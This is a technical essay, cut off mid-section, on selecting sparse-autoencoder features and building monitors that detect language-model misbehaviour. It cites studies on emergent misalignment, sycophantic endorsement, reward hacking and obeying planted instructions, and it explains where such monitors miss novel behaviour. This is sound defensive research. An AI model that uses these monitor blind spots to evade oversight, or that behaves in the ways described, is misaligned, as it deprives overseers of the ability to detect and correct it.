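Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to show the reverse pattern, and those in between had low scores on both. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced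 a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues tested SAE latents on a steering benchmark, keeping only those with output scores of at least 0.1. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, this filter raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filtered results were two to three times better than the benchmark's published figures for SAEs, but much of that gain didn't come from the filter, since the unfiltered runs had already beaten the published figures. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter.

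A watch list may need both kinds of feature. To detect a planted instruction in a web page, the overseer needs features that follow the input, and can reasonably score them by the difference in means between pages with and without such instructions. To detect that the agent is about to obey the instruction, the overseer should compare cases where it obeyed with cases where it read the same kind of instruction and ignored it. Attribution can then show which of the resulting features contribute to obeying. The overseer should not discard a latent because its input and output scores are low, since both scores are based on particular tokens. A latent that responds to threats however they are worded, or to a plan the model has not yet put into words, could score low on both.

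### Attribution and misaligned completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI compared attribution with activation differences on two models that sometimes misbehaved. The first had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other areas too. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They sampled good and bad completions of the same prompts, 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second, and selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the bad and good completions. For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate well-behaved one.

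In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution than by activation difference could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This is to be expected, because the test measures causal influence and attribution estimates it. The two methods also differ in that the activation differences come from two models and the attributions from one, so the comparison doesn't show how attribution would compare with a difference in means between good and bad outputs of a single model.

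The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest effects of any latent tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, but the texts that activate it most are long political arguments. Despite its large effect on both behaviours, it would probably be a poor detector of them on its own, because it would flag a good deal of ordinary political writing. An analyst who labelled it from those texts might also leave it off the list as irrelevant.

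Another obstacle to using these latents in a monitor is that Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged attribution over the prompt tokens, which both completions in a pair share. The activations on those tokens are identical, so the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients. A monitor that read only the prompt would get the same values whether a good or a bad answer followed. It would also have to read the latents on the answer, and the study did not test how well they separate good answers from bad ones there.

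A ranking should also consider features that become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activations fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. It found that several related to a helpful-assistant persona and helped cause aligned behaviour. Ranking by the absolute difference in activation, rather than by the largest increase, would include such latents.

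### From a ranking to a monitor

Tillman and Mossing used this procedure to choose the latents for their GPT-4o classifiers, scoring each latent by the absolute difference in means. They ranked the latents first because fitting a regression to all 512,000 was inefficient. They tested the classifiers on four tasks.

| Task | Positive test cases | Negative test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment in a passage | 149 | 373 |
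| Violence in a passage | 222 | 300 |
| Correct or false answers to hard factual questions | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 871 | 835 |

About 1,000 latents worked best regardless of the number of training examples, but performance did not depend much on the number of latents. In the most extreme case, ten latents were competitive for harassment. The number matters more for the people who have to check the features, so an overseer should plot performance against the number of latents, k, and pick the smallest list that comes close to the best result.

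The measure on that plot has to be relevant. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) ranked latents by probe coefficient and chose the smallest k that reached 90% of the effect of 327 latents, which was 256 for one model and 296 for two others. But it measured the effect on the probe's own output, so the curve shows how the probe's weights are distributed, not how many features the model needs. Tillman and Mossing used AUROC, which is closer to what an overseer wants but doesn't show whether ten latents would match 1,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate.

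With enough labelled data, the selected latents did better than asking GPT-4o whether a passage fitted the category, especially for false answers. They did poorly on film reviews with few training examples. Tillman and Mossing traced this to taking the maximum activation over tokens, since most of the information about sentiment seems to be in the activations at the last token. Using only the last token's activations improved the results.

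Tillman and Mossing tested the harassment and violence latents on two kinds of unfamiliar text, changing either the language from English to others or the format between single messages and multi-turn conversations. Results were mixed, and the latents did worst when the language changed. This may be because a difference in means computed on English passages ranks latents for English insults above latents for hostility in any language. An overseer can check for this by ranking the latents separately on each language or data source, and can then prefer those that score well on all of them.

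Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. They call this evidence anecdotal, but for common harms with plenty of labeled examples, a classifier like that is the right text monitor to compare with a watch list.

### A monitor that uses every latent

Not every monitor built on an SAE selects latents. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded instead of doing the task properly. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions and, separately, on examples of reward hacking. They then trained an SAE with 8,000 latents on each of the last four layers.

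For each token and layer, their monitor puts all 8,000 latents on a common scale and uses principal component analysis to compress them into fewer weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. A logistic regression turns those sums into a probability of reward hacking. The monitor averages the probabilities over the tokens and the four layers and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

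Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor only on activations from the fully benign and fully reward-hacking versions, but also tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of bad cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The scores treat GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the truth.

| Share of reward-hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
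|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These are good results for versions that were not in the monitor's training data, but they do not include the false-alarm rate, and Wilhelm and colleagues did not set the 0.5 threshold to fit an alarm budget. Another concern is that the training labels record which version of the model produced the activations, not whether a particular answer cheated, so the regression may partly have learned to recognise the fine-tuning.

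Using all 32,000 latents adds under 2% to the computation in Llama's forward pass, by the same arithmetic as before. But checking them all by hand would take 16,000 hours at half an hour each, which is impractical. A shortlist is easy to extract because scaling, principal component analysis and the weighted sum inside a logistic regression are all linear, so together they reduce to one weight per latent at each layer. An overseer could rank the latents by those weights, keep the top k, refit the regression and measure how much performance falls.

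### Near-duplicates in the top k

A near-copy of a high-scoring feature usually scores high too, so near-duplicates can fill the top k and leave no room for features that detect a less common form of the behaviour. Pooling different behaviours before scoring makes this worse. Suppose a latent fires with the value 10 on every case of one behaviour, but that behaviour makes up only 5% of the bad cases. Its difference in means is then at most 0.5, and latents for the more common behaviours will fill the list. The overseer can limit this by ranking features separately for each behaviour and taking some from each ranking.

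Near-duplicates are common among the latents that a ranking is likely to select. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) surveyed more than 600 SAEs and called two latents redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the quarter of latents that account for the largest share of total activation had, on average, 1.64 times as many redundant partners as all active latents in the same dictionary. The difference in means also favours latents with large activations, so it probably selects many from this group.

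Two latents with similar decoder directions can fire on different inputs, so a monitor may need both. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in Pythia-160M that push the model's output in nearly the same direction, although one fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test text, but only seven times together. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places. A better test for duplicates is whether two latents fire on the same bad cases.

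Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found the opposite problem, where a ranking leaves out useful features related to the top ones. SAEs often split one concept across several latents, and some of these can rank low even though they steer the model well. In one test, the researchers kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered the model better than the top 100. The researchers then tried adding latents similar to the highest-ranked ones, which usually improved steering success by a few percentage points or less. For monitoring, adding similar latents helps only if they respond to bad cases that the list would otherwise miss.

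### When ranking is good enough

Ranking finds the best list of k features when the value F(S) of a list S is the sum of its features' scores s_j. Swapping any feature for one with a higher score then raises F, so no list of k features has a higher value than the top k.

This can hold for AUROC too. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in bad and harmless cases. Let δ_j be feature j's difference in means divided by its standard deviation. The best weighted sum of the features in S then separates the two classes by Δ standard deviations, where

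Δ² = Σ δ_j² and AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2),

and Φ is the normal distribution function. Choosing the k largest values of |δ_j| therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. One feature with δ = 1 has an AUROC of 0.76, and ten independent ones reach 0.99, whereas ten copies of the same feature would stay at 0.76.

Simple rankings can do well even though real features are not independent. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods of choosing up to eight neurons to detect over 100 properties of text in seven models. With eight neurons, ranking by difference in means gave an average F1 of 0.890 and took 0.3 seconds. Ranking by probe coefficient gave 0.906 in 7.8 seconds, and a search designed to find the best subset gave 0.902 in 53 seconds. The search was only a partial test of ranking, because it considered just the 50 neurons with the largest differences in means and often reached its one-minute limit.

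Whether the difference in means or the probe coefficient is the better score seems to depend on the data. In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, the difference in means did slightly better for one or two neurons and the probe coefficient for three or more. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which tested concepts that tend to occur together, found the reverse: the probe coefficient did better with few neurons, and the difference in means generally overtook it between five and ten. Both scores take little compute, so an overseer can try both.

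Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast ranking to find promising neurons and a more careful method to choose among them. Making a shortlist first also makes it feasible to check pairs of features for overlap, since a shortlist of 1,000 latents contains about 500,000 pairs, compared with about 131 billion in a dictionary of 512,000.

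## Choosing features that cover different cases

Ranking features individually wastes places on the list when several high-scoring features catch the same cases. Greedy selection, the standard remedy in sensor placement, chooses one feature at a time and, after each choice, rescores the remaining candidates by what they would add to the features already chosen. For some objectives, mathematicians have proved a limit on how far the resulting list can fall short of the best one.

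### Coverage

The simplest such objective is coverage, the number of known bad cases on which at least one watched feature fires. A feature fires on a case if its value exceeds its own threshold. If H_j is the set of bad cases on which feature j fires, then

F(S) = |∪ H_j|, with the union over all features j in S.

The overseer has to set the thresholds first. One way is to set each threshold so that its feature fires on at most α/k of harmless cases, which keeps any list of k features within the false-alarm budget α.

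Suppose there are twelve bad cases, five candidate features and room for three.

| Feature | Fires on cases | Cases caught alone | New cases once A is on the list | New cases once A and D are on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 6 | – | – |
| B | 1–5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2–6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 7–10 | 4 | 4 | – |
| E | 11–12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ranking features by the number of cases each catches selects A, B and C, which together catch only six cases because B and C catch only cases that A already catches. Greedy selection also starts with A, but then picks D, which adds four cases, and E, which adds two. Together, A, D and E catch all twelve cases, even though E has the lowest individual score of the five features.

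Ranking is still common in work on SAE monitors. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) uses latents from Gemma 3 models to monitor the topic of a text, and keeps 150 latents in each of ten layers. Two of its selection rules rank latents individually, one by total activation and the other by how much a latent's average activation differs between topics. A third fits a penalised probe to all the latents at once, which partly accounts for overlap between them. None of the rules measures how many cases the selected latents would miss.

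### Diminishing returns

The gain from adding feature v to list S is

Δ(v | S) = F(S ∪ {v}) − F(S).

F is monotone if this gain is never negative. It is submodular if the gain never grows as the list gets longer, that is, if

Δ(v | S) ≥ Δ(v | T) whenever S is contained in T and v is not in T.

Coverage is monotone because adding a feature cannot undo a detection. It is also submodular because any case that v newly catches when added to the longer list T is one it would also newly catch when added to the shorter list S. In the example, B's gain falls from five cases to zero once A is on the list. If no two features fired on the same case, gains would never fall and ranking would be enough.

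Several useful variants of F(S) are also monotone and submodular. The overseer can give severe cases more weight, or assign a value M_ij to feature j catching case i. For example, M_ij could be 1 if the feature fires before a harmful action takes effect and 0.3 if it fires afterwards. F(S) is then the sum, over all cases, of the highest M_ij among the watched features. Alexanderian (2026) proves that this function is submodular in *A brief note on submodular optimization*. Another variant counts up to two detections per case, which rewards lists with a backup feature. The mutual information between the watched features and the behaviour is submodular only under certain conditions.

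### How close greedy selection comes to the best list

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best list, because it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose P fires on cases 1–6, Q on 7–12 and G on 4–10, and the list has room for two features. Greedy selection picks G first because it catches the most cases, seven. It then picks P, which adds three cases, over Q, which would add only two. G and P together catch ten cases, but P and Q would have caught all twelve.

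Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value of F that any list of k features can have, if F is monotone, submodular and zero for the empty list.

The proof follows the gap between the greedy list and the best list. Let OPT be the value of the best list and S_t the greedy list after t steps, so the gap is OPT − F(S_t). Adding all k features of the best list to S_t would raise F to at least OPT, because F is monotone. Because of diminishing returns, those features' separate gains must sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them has a gain of at least 1/k of the gap. Greedy selection picks the feature with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps,

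OPT − F(S_k) ≤ (1 − 1/k)^k · OPT ≤ OPT/e.

The middle expression gives a better guarantee for short lists, 75% for two features and 65% for ten. The list of G and P reaches 83%. According to a survey by Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for every monotone submodular F, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

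The guarantee is relative to the best list, which may be poor. If the best 100 latents in a dictionary catch 40% of the bad cases, greedy selection is guaranteed to catch only about 25%.

### Checking a list after selection

Once a list exists, the overseer can calculate a bound for that particular list, which is often more informative than the 63% guarantee. The first steps of the proof hold for any list S, so

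OPT ≤ F(S) + the sum of the k largest gains Δ(v | S).

The overseer computes the bound by finding how many cases each unused feature would add to the finished list, then adding the k largest gains to the number the list already catches. In the first example, the ranked list A, B, C catches six cases. D would add four and E two, so the best list of three catches at most twelve, and the ranked list may catch only half as many as the best. No unused feature would add anything to A, D and E, so no list of three is better. G and P catch ten cases, and the only remaining gain is Q's two, so the bound is twelve and the pair catches at least 83% as many cases as the best pair.

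A reviewer can apply the bound to any list, whether it was chosen by ranking, expert judgement or some other method. Computing it takes one pass over the candidates. The bound can make a good list look worse than it is, because the features left off the list may cover some of the same cases, and the sum counts those cases more than once.

### Lazy evaluation

Choosing 100 latents from 512,000 takes about 51 million gain calculations if the overseer recomputes every gain at every step. For plain coverage with 1,000 bad cases, an ordinary computer can do all the counting in seconds, using a 64-megabyte table that records which latents fire on which cases. But if F is the performance of a classifier, and each calculation requires a tenth of a second to refit it, the same search takes about two months.

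Lazy evaluation avoids most of these calculations. Since gains can only fall as the list grows, a candidate's gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on its current gain. The program keeps the candidates sorted by their last known gain and recomputes only the top one. If the updated gain is at least as high as the next candidate's old gain, no other candidate can have a higher gain, so the program adds that top candidate to the list.

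In the twelve-case example, the program first computes all five gains and picks A. It then recomputes the gains for B and C, which both fall from five to zero, and for D, which stays at four. E's old gain is only two, so the program adds D to the list without recomputing E's gain. In the last step, it recomputes only E's gain. This takes nine calculations instead of twelve, and the saving is usually much larger when there are many candidates. Apart from ties, lazy evaluation gives the same list as recomputing every gain at each step.

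For larger problems, stochastic greedy selection evaluates only a random sample of the candidates at each step. With samples of (n/k)·ln(1/ε) candidates, it reaches at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible value on average. For 512,000 latents, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, each sample contains about 23,600 latents, and the whole search takes about 2.4 million calculations.

### Features with unequal costs

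An analyst may need ten minutes to check one feature and a day to check another. If feature j takes c_j hours to check, the overseer can limit the total checking time of the chosen features, Σ c_j ≤ B, instead of limiting their number.

The limit B can also apply to false alarms. Let p_j be the share of harmless cases on which feature j fires, and set B to α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Any list whose p_j values add up to at most B then has a combined false-alarm rate of at most α, and the features no longer need equal shares of α. The overseer can also enter the same latent several times with different thresholds, as separate candidates that differ in their false-alarm rates and in the cases they catch.

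Choosing features by gain alone works badly when some take much longer to check than others, because one slow feature can use up the available time. Ranking features by gain per hour can also fail. Suppose ten hours are available for checking. One feature takes an hour and catches two cases, and another takes ten hours and catches ten. The first has the higher gain per hour, so it is chosen, which leaves too little time for the second, and only two cases are caught instead of ten. Leskovec (2009) uses a similar example in lecture slides to show that the result can be arbitrarily far from the best.

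The slides also present a solution called CELF (cost-effective lazy forward selection), which Leskovec and colleagues published in 2007. It runs greedy selection twice, once by gain per unit of budget used and once by gain alone, and keeps the better list. That list reaches at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible value. Dutta and colleagues describe a method that restores the 63% guarantee by starting the search from every set of up to three features that fits the budget. But it takes on the order of n^5 calculations for n features, or 10^15 for a shortlist of 1,000, so it is impractical here.

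The overseer may also want quotas, such as at most ten features from any one layer. Greedy selection can meet these by skipping features from any group that has reached its quota, and it still achieves at least half of the best value possible under the quotas.

### Water networks and blogs

The best-known tests of these methods come from monitoring water supplies. In a 2006 competition, the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, 13 teams placed sensors in a 12,527-node model of a city's water network. The organisers supplied 3.6 million contamination scenarios, differing in where and when the contaminant entered. They compared placements in 30 settings, on measures such as the time to detection and the number of people affected. A team earned a point in each setting where no other entry was at least as good on every measure and better on one. The team that used greedy selection scored 24% higher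 than the runner-up. Choosing 20 sensors took about 30 hours with ordinary greedy selection and about one hour with lazy evaluation.

Producing the cases took much more work than choosing the sensors. Leskovec's slides report a month of simulation on 50 machines for one metropolitan network with 21,000 nodes. An overseer should likewise expect collecting and labelling bad cases to take far longer than running the selection.

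CELF can also choose which blogs to read in order to learn of big stories early. The candidates were 45,000 blogs, with 10.5 million posts from 2006, and the cases were 17,589 stories that had spread from blog to blog. A blog's value for a story was the number of posts about that story that appeared after the blog's own. The best simple ranking, which ordered blogs by their number of links, did about 45% worse than CELF.

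That comparison overstates what an overseer would gain by switching from a good ranking to greedy selection. The number of links measures a blog's popularity, not how early it covers stories, so part of the difference comes from the poor score rather than from ignoring overlap. The water competition shows that greedy selection can beat serious alternatives, but the other teams used genetic algorithms, exact solvers and expert judgement, so it doesn't show how much greedy selection gains over a ranking on the same objective.

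The blog test also shows how much the results depend on the way monitoring effort is measured. When CELF limited only the number of blogs, it chose large ones, and reaching a certain score meant reading 10,710 posts. When it limited the number of posts instead, 1,500 were enough for the same score. However, the second list consisted largely of blogs that summarised other blogs, and they picked up stories about three days later. An overseer who considers only the effort of checking features could similarly end up, without noticing, with features that are easy to check but fire after the harm is done. Giving early detections a higher value M_ij guards against this.

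Researchers have also begun to use coverage to select parts of neural networks or explanations of their behaviour. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses greedy selection to find up to K explanations that together account for as many images as possible. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, selects places in a language model where an intervention can steer its output. One of the paper's two selection methods scores each candidate by how far it moves the output in the desired direction on each prompt, but stops counting a prompt once the chosen candidates have covered the required change. Later choices therefore favour candidates that work on prompts the earlier ones did not cover. This is close to what is needed for choosing features to monitor, although a feature that is good for steering may be a poor detector.

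### Features that are useful only together

The 63% guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which some monitors don't have. Suppose one feature fires when a file contains an instruction, and another fires when the agent changes its plan. Each fires on a lot of harmless work, so the monitor raises an alarm only when both fire. Adding either one first gains nothing, so greedy selection may never pick either, even though the pair might catch twenty cases.

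One remedy is to treat the pair as a single candidate that takes up two places. A full dictionary has too many pairs to test, so the overseer would do this only for a shortlist.

The same problem arises in a milder form when a classifier combines the features into one score. Suppose one latent responds to both harmful intent and the topic of computer security, and another responds only to the topic. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the response to intent. If intent and topic vary independently and by equal amounts, the first latent alone explains 50% of the variance in intent, the second alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it.

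Alexanderian gives an example with three physical sensors, two of which have correlated errors. The second sensor adds 0.66 units of information when only the first is in place, but 0.78 when the first and third are, because the third helps correct the second's errors.

Lazy evaluation can go wrong in such cases. The topic latent starts with a gain of zero, so it stays at the bottom of the sorted list even after the first latent has made it valuable. The overseer should recompute all the gains at each step, or at least from time to time.

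### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, extended the guarantee to objectives that are only approximately submodular. They studied how to choose k variables that best predict another variable by linear regression, with F equal to R², the share of its variance that the prediction explains. Their submodularity ratio γ compares features' separate gains with their joint gain:

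γ = the smallest value of [Σ Δ(v | L)] / [F(L ∪ T) − F(L)].

The sum is over the features v in T. L is a list of features already chosen, T is a set of up to k further features, and the minimum is over all L and T that share no features and for which adding T to L gives a positive joint gain. If F is submodular, the separate gains sum to at least the joint gain, so γ is at least 1. For the intent and topic latents, the separate gains from an empty list are 0.5 and 0 and the joint gain is 1, so γ = 0.5. For the pair that fires only together, γ = 0.

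Only one step of the proof changes. The separate gains now sum to at least γ times the gap, so each choice closes at least γ/k of it. After k steps, greedy selection has reached at least

1 − e^(−γ)

of the best value. This is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 18% for γ = 0.2. When γ = 0 there is no guarantee at all.

The ratio γ explains why greedy selection often works well on correlated features, but an overseer can rarely calculate it, because that requires taking a minimum over an enormous number of sets. Das and Kempe prove that γ is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix, which is easy to compute. However, that eigenvalue is close to zero whenever two features are nearly identical, as they often are in an SAE dictionary. In their experiments on two real data sets and one artificial one, γ was considerably larger than the smallest eigenvalues,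 which were near zero. For a watch list with a combined score, the ratio is a reason to try greedy selection, but only a test on new cases can show how well the resulting list works.

### Penalties for false alarms

It is tempting to put false alarms directly into the objective:

F(S) = bad cases caught − λ × harmless cases flagged.

Subtracting a penalty for false alarms from F removes the guarantee for greedy selection, because a new feature can now lower F and features that share false alarms make each other more valuable. Suppose λ = 1 and two features each catch two bad cases, with no overlap, but flag the same three harmless ones. Each alone is worth 2 − 3 = −1, while the pair is worth 4 − 3 = 1. Greedy selection that stops when no single feature helps would return an empty list.

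A better algorithm won't solve this problem in general. *Maximizing the Margin between Desirable and Undesirable Elements in a Covering Problem* (Boileau, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies this objective with λ = 1 and no limit on the number of sets. It shows that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best value is computationally hard. Finding the exact optimum is hard even when each set contains only one wanted and one unwanted element.

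The objective F(S) = bad cases caught − λ·Σ p_j subtracts a penalty for each feature's own false alarms. It is still submodular but no longer monotone, since adding a feature can lower F. Dutta and colleagues give an example where greedy selection does badly on this kind of objective. One of n items is worth slightly more than any other single item, but choosing it makes all the others worthless. Greedy selection takes that item first and ends up with a value of about 1, although the other items together were worth n − 1. Choosing at random among the k items with the highest gains at each step reaches at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best value on average, provided F is never negative.

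It is simpler to limit false alarms than to include them in the objective, either by using equal thresholds or by capping the sum of p_j over the chosen features. F then measures only coverage, and the guarantees hold. The limit is cautious because it adds up the features' false alarms as if they never overlapped. After selection, the overseer can measure the list's actual false-alarm rate on fresh harmless cases and, if it is below the limit, lower some thresholds or add features.

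Maximising the lowest detection rate across behaviours also falls outside the guarantee.

### Cases that nobody has collected

Coverage counts only the bad cases in the overseer's collection, and a large dictionary makes it easy to cover those cases by chance. If each of 512,000 latents fires on 0.01% of harmless cases, and latents unrelated to the behaviour fire on bad cases at the same rate, about 51 unrelated latents will fire on any given bad case. Greedy selection can therefore raise coverage to 100% by adding unrelated latents.

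Requiring each added feature to catch a minimum number of new cases prevents most of this. If 50 bad cases remain uncovered and the firings are independent, about six unrelated latents are expected to fire on at least two of them, but only 0.01 on three or more. The overseer could therefore stop adding features when none catches at least three new cases. Near-copies of a case should count as one, since a latent that fires on one copy by accident will probably fire on the others too.

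Greedy selection also removes backups. In the twelve-case example, it drops B and C because A already catches their cases. If attackers find a new wording that B detects but A doesn't, the list of A, D and E will miss it, while the ranked list would catch it. If greedy selection counts up to two detections per case, it picks A, then B or C, and then D. This list catches ten of the twelve cases, five of them twice. Whether the backup is worth two missed cases depends on how much the overseer expects future cases to differ from the collected ones.

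The comparison with water networks is weakest when it comes to simulating failures. Engineers know how water flows, so they can simulate contamination at any junction and any hour, including events that have never happened. An overseer can generate variations on a known jailbreak, but has no simulator that produces every way a model might misbehave. If eight cases of a new behaviour appeared and none of the watched features fired on them, coverage would drop from twelve out of twelve to twelve out of twenty. Greedy selection would not have added a feature that fires only on the new behaviour, because that feature would have added no coverage on the original twelve cases.

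## Choosing features by the information they carry

Under a coverage objective, a feature counts only for catching bad cases that someone has already collected. Information theory offers two other objectives. One is to choose features that reveal as much as possible about all the unmonitored features, which requires no bad cases. The other is to choose features that reveal as much as possible about a label, such as whether an answer is deceptive. This requires labelled examples, but a feature can count even if it only shifts the odds of the label. The two objectives can lead to entirely different sets of features.

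### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. A quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x) has entropy

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that reads "deceptive" in 1% of cases and "honest" otherwise has only 0.081 bits, because a guess of "honest" is nearly always right. H(X | Z) is the average entropy that remains in X for someone who knows Z, and mutual information is the reduction:

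I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z).

It is zero when X and Z are independent, and X tells as much about Z as Z does about X.

A normally distributed feature with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. This entropy increases with variance, so ranking normal features by entropy puts them in the same order as ranking them by variance.

### Predicting the features nobody watches

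Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, wanted to place a few thermometers so that their readings would predict the temperature everywhere else in a building. They treated the temperatures at all candidate locations as jointly normal, with a covariance matrix Σ that contains the variance at each location and the covariance of each pair. If the thermometers are at the locations in A, the variance that remains at another location y is

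σ²(y | A) = Σ_yy − Σ_yA Σ_AA⁻¹ Σ_Ay.

The subtracted term is the part of y's variance that the readings predict.

A natural aim is to minimise the uncertainty that remains about the other locations, H(rest | A). This equals H(all) − H(A), and H(all) is fixed, so the best list is the one with the highest entropy, H(A). Greedy selection then adds whichever location has the largest σ²(y | A). But adding a location to the list also removes it from the rest, which can reduce the remaining uncertainty even if the location reveals nothing about any other. In practice the entropy criterion spreads thermometers along the outer walls, where part of the area each could give information about lies outside the building.

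Krause and colleagues instead used a criterion that Caselton and Zidek proposed in 1984, the mutual information between the chosen locations and the others. Adding y to the list A changes it by

H(y | A) − H(y | rest),

where "rest" now means every unwatched location except y. The first term is high when the current list predicts y poorly. The second is low when the unwatched locations predict y well, which means that y in turn says a lot about them. For normal variables the gain is half the logarithm of a ratio of conditional variances:

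½ ln [σ²(y | A) / σ²(y | rest)].

The same formulas apply when the candidates are latents. An overseer who logs a thousand latents chosen this way could later estimate many of the others without running the model again. The logged latents might also reveal a behaviour that nobody has seen before, if it affects features correlated with them.

### Three features

Suppose features X1 and X2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and feature X3 has variance 1.2 and is independent of both. The list of features to monitor is empty so far.

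| Feature | Variance | Variance given the other two | Entropy (nats) | Gain in mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| X2 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| X3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.51 | 0 |

The entropy criterion picks X3 first because it has the largest variance. Mutual information favours X1 or X2, since either one predicts 81% of the other's variance. X3 has a gain of zero because it carries no information about the other two.

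Now suppose that X3 is the only feature that responds when the model is about to sabotage its work, which happens rarely. Because X3 correlates with no other feature, the mutual-information criterion gives it the same value as pure noise. In a large dictionary, some other candidate will nearly always have a positive gain, so X3 may never be selected.

The entropy criterion selects X3 here only because X3 has a large variance, and rare signals usually have small variances. A latent that has the value 10 on 0.01% of tokens and 0 on the others has a variance of 0.01, a hundredth of X1's, so the entropy criterion would pass over it too. If every latent were rescaled to a variance of 1, the criterion could select this one, but also any other latent that rarely fires. Rescaling doesn't change the mutual-information gain, which depends only on a ratio.

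The overseer therefore can't use either criterion to decide which danger signals to watch. But if the overseer already knows that a feature matters, a gain near zero means that no weighted sum of the other features can replace it, so it needs to be monitored directly.

### What the guarantee requires

This form of mutual information is submodular but not monotone. When every feature is on the list, the objective returns to zero because there is nothing left to predict. In the example, adding X2 after X1 lowers the objective by 0.83 nats, because X2 was the only feature that X1 helped to predict.

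Krause and colleagues prove that greedy selection still reaches at least

(1 − 1/e)(OPT − kε),

provided that adding a location to any list of up to 2k locations never lowers the objective by more than ε. They show that ε can be made as small as one likes if the covariance varies continuously from place to place, the thermometers have some measurement noise, and the grid of candidate locations is fine enough. On a fine grid, every thermometer has plenty of unwatched neighbours to inform about.

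The proof would not apply to latents even if they were normally distributed, because a dictionary of latents has no grid to refine and may contain pairs of near-duplicates that are unrelated to anything else. Adding the second of such a pair lowers the objective sharply, as X2 did.

Near-duplicates also distort the first choices. Suppose all features have variance 1. A feature with a single near-copy, at a correlation of 0.99, has an initial gain of 1.96 nats. Another feature has a correlation of 0.5 with each of a hundred otherwise unrelated features, and its gain is only 1.77 nats, although it carries information about all hundred. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to every feature, as Krause and colleagues did with their rainfall data, changes the gains to 0.83 and 1.06 nats and so reverses the order. An overseer should either add noise or merge near-duplicates before selecting.

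The full guarantee holds for a related objective, which measures how much noisy readings at A reveal about all the locations, including those in A. With noise variance σ², this objective equals ½ ln det(I + Σ_AA/σ²). *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (Crowley and Esnaola, 2024) proves that it is both monotone and submodular for normal variables. However, it includes a feature's information about itself, so high variance counts again. With σ² = 0.1, X3 has a gain of 1.28 nats and X1 a gain of 1.20, so greedy selection starts with X3, as it does under entropy.

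### Temperature and rainfall

Krause and colleagues compared the criteria on two sets of measurements. The first came from 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory in Berkeley. They used three days of readings to estimate the covariances and the next two days for testing. The second was daily rainfall from 1949 to 1994 in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon, about 50 kilometres apart. They used the first two-thirds of the rainy days for estimation.

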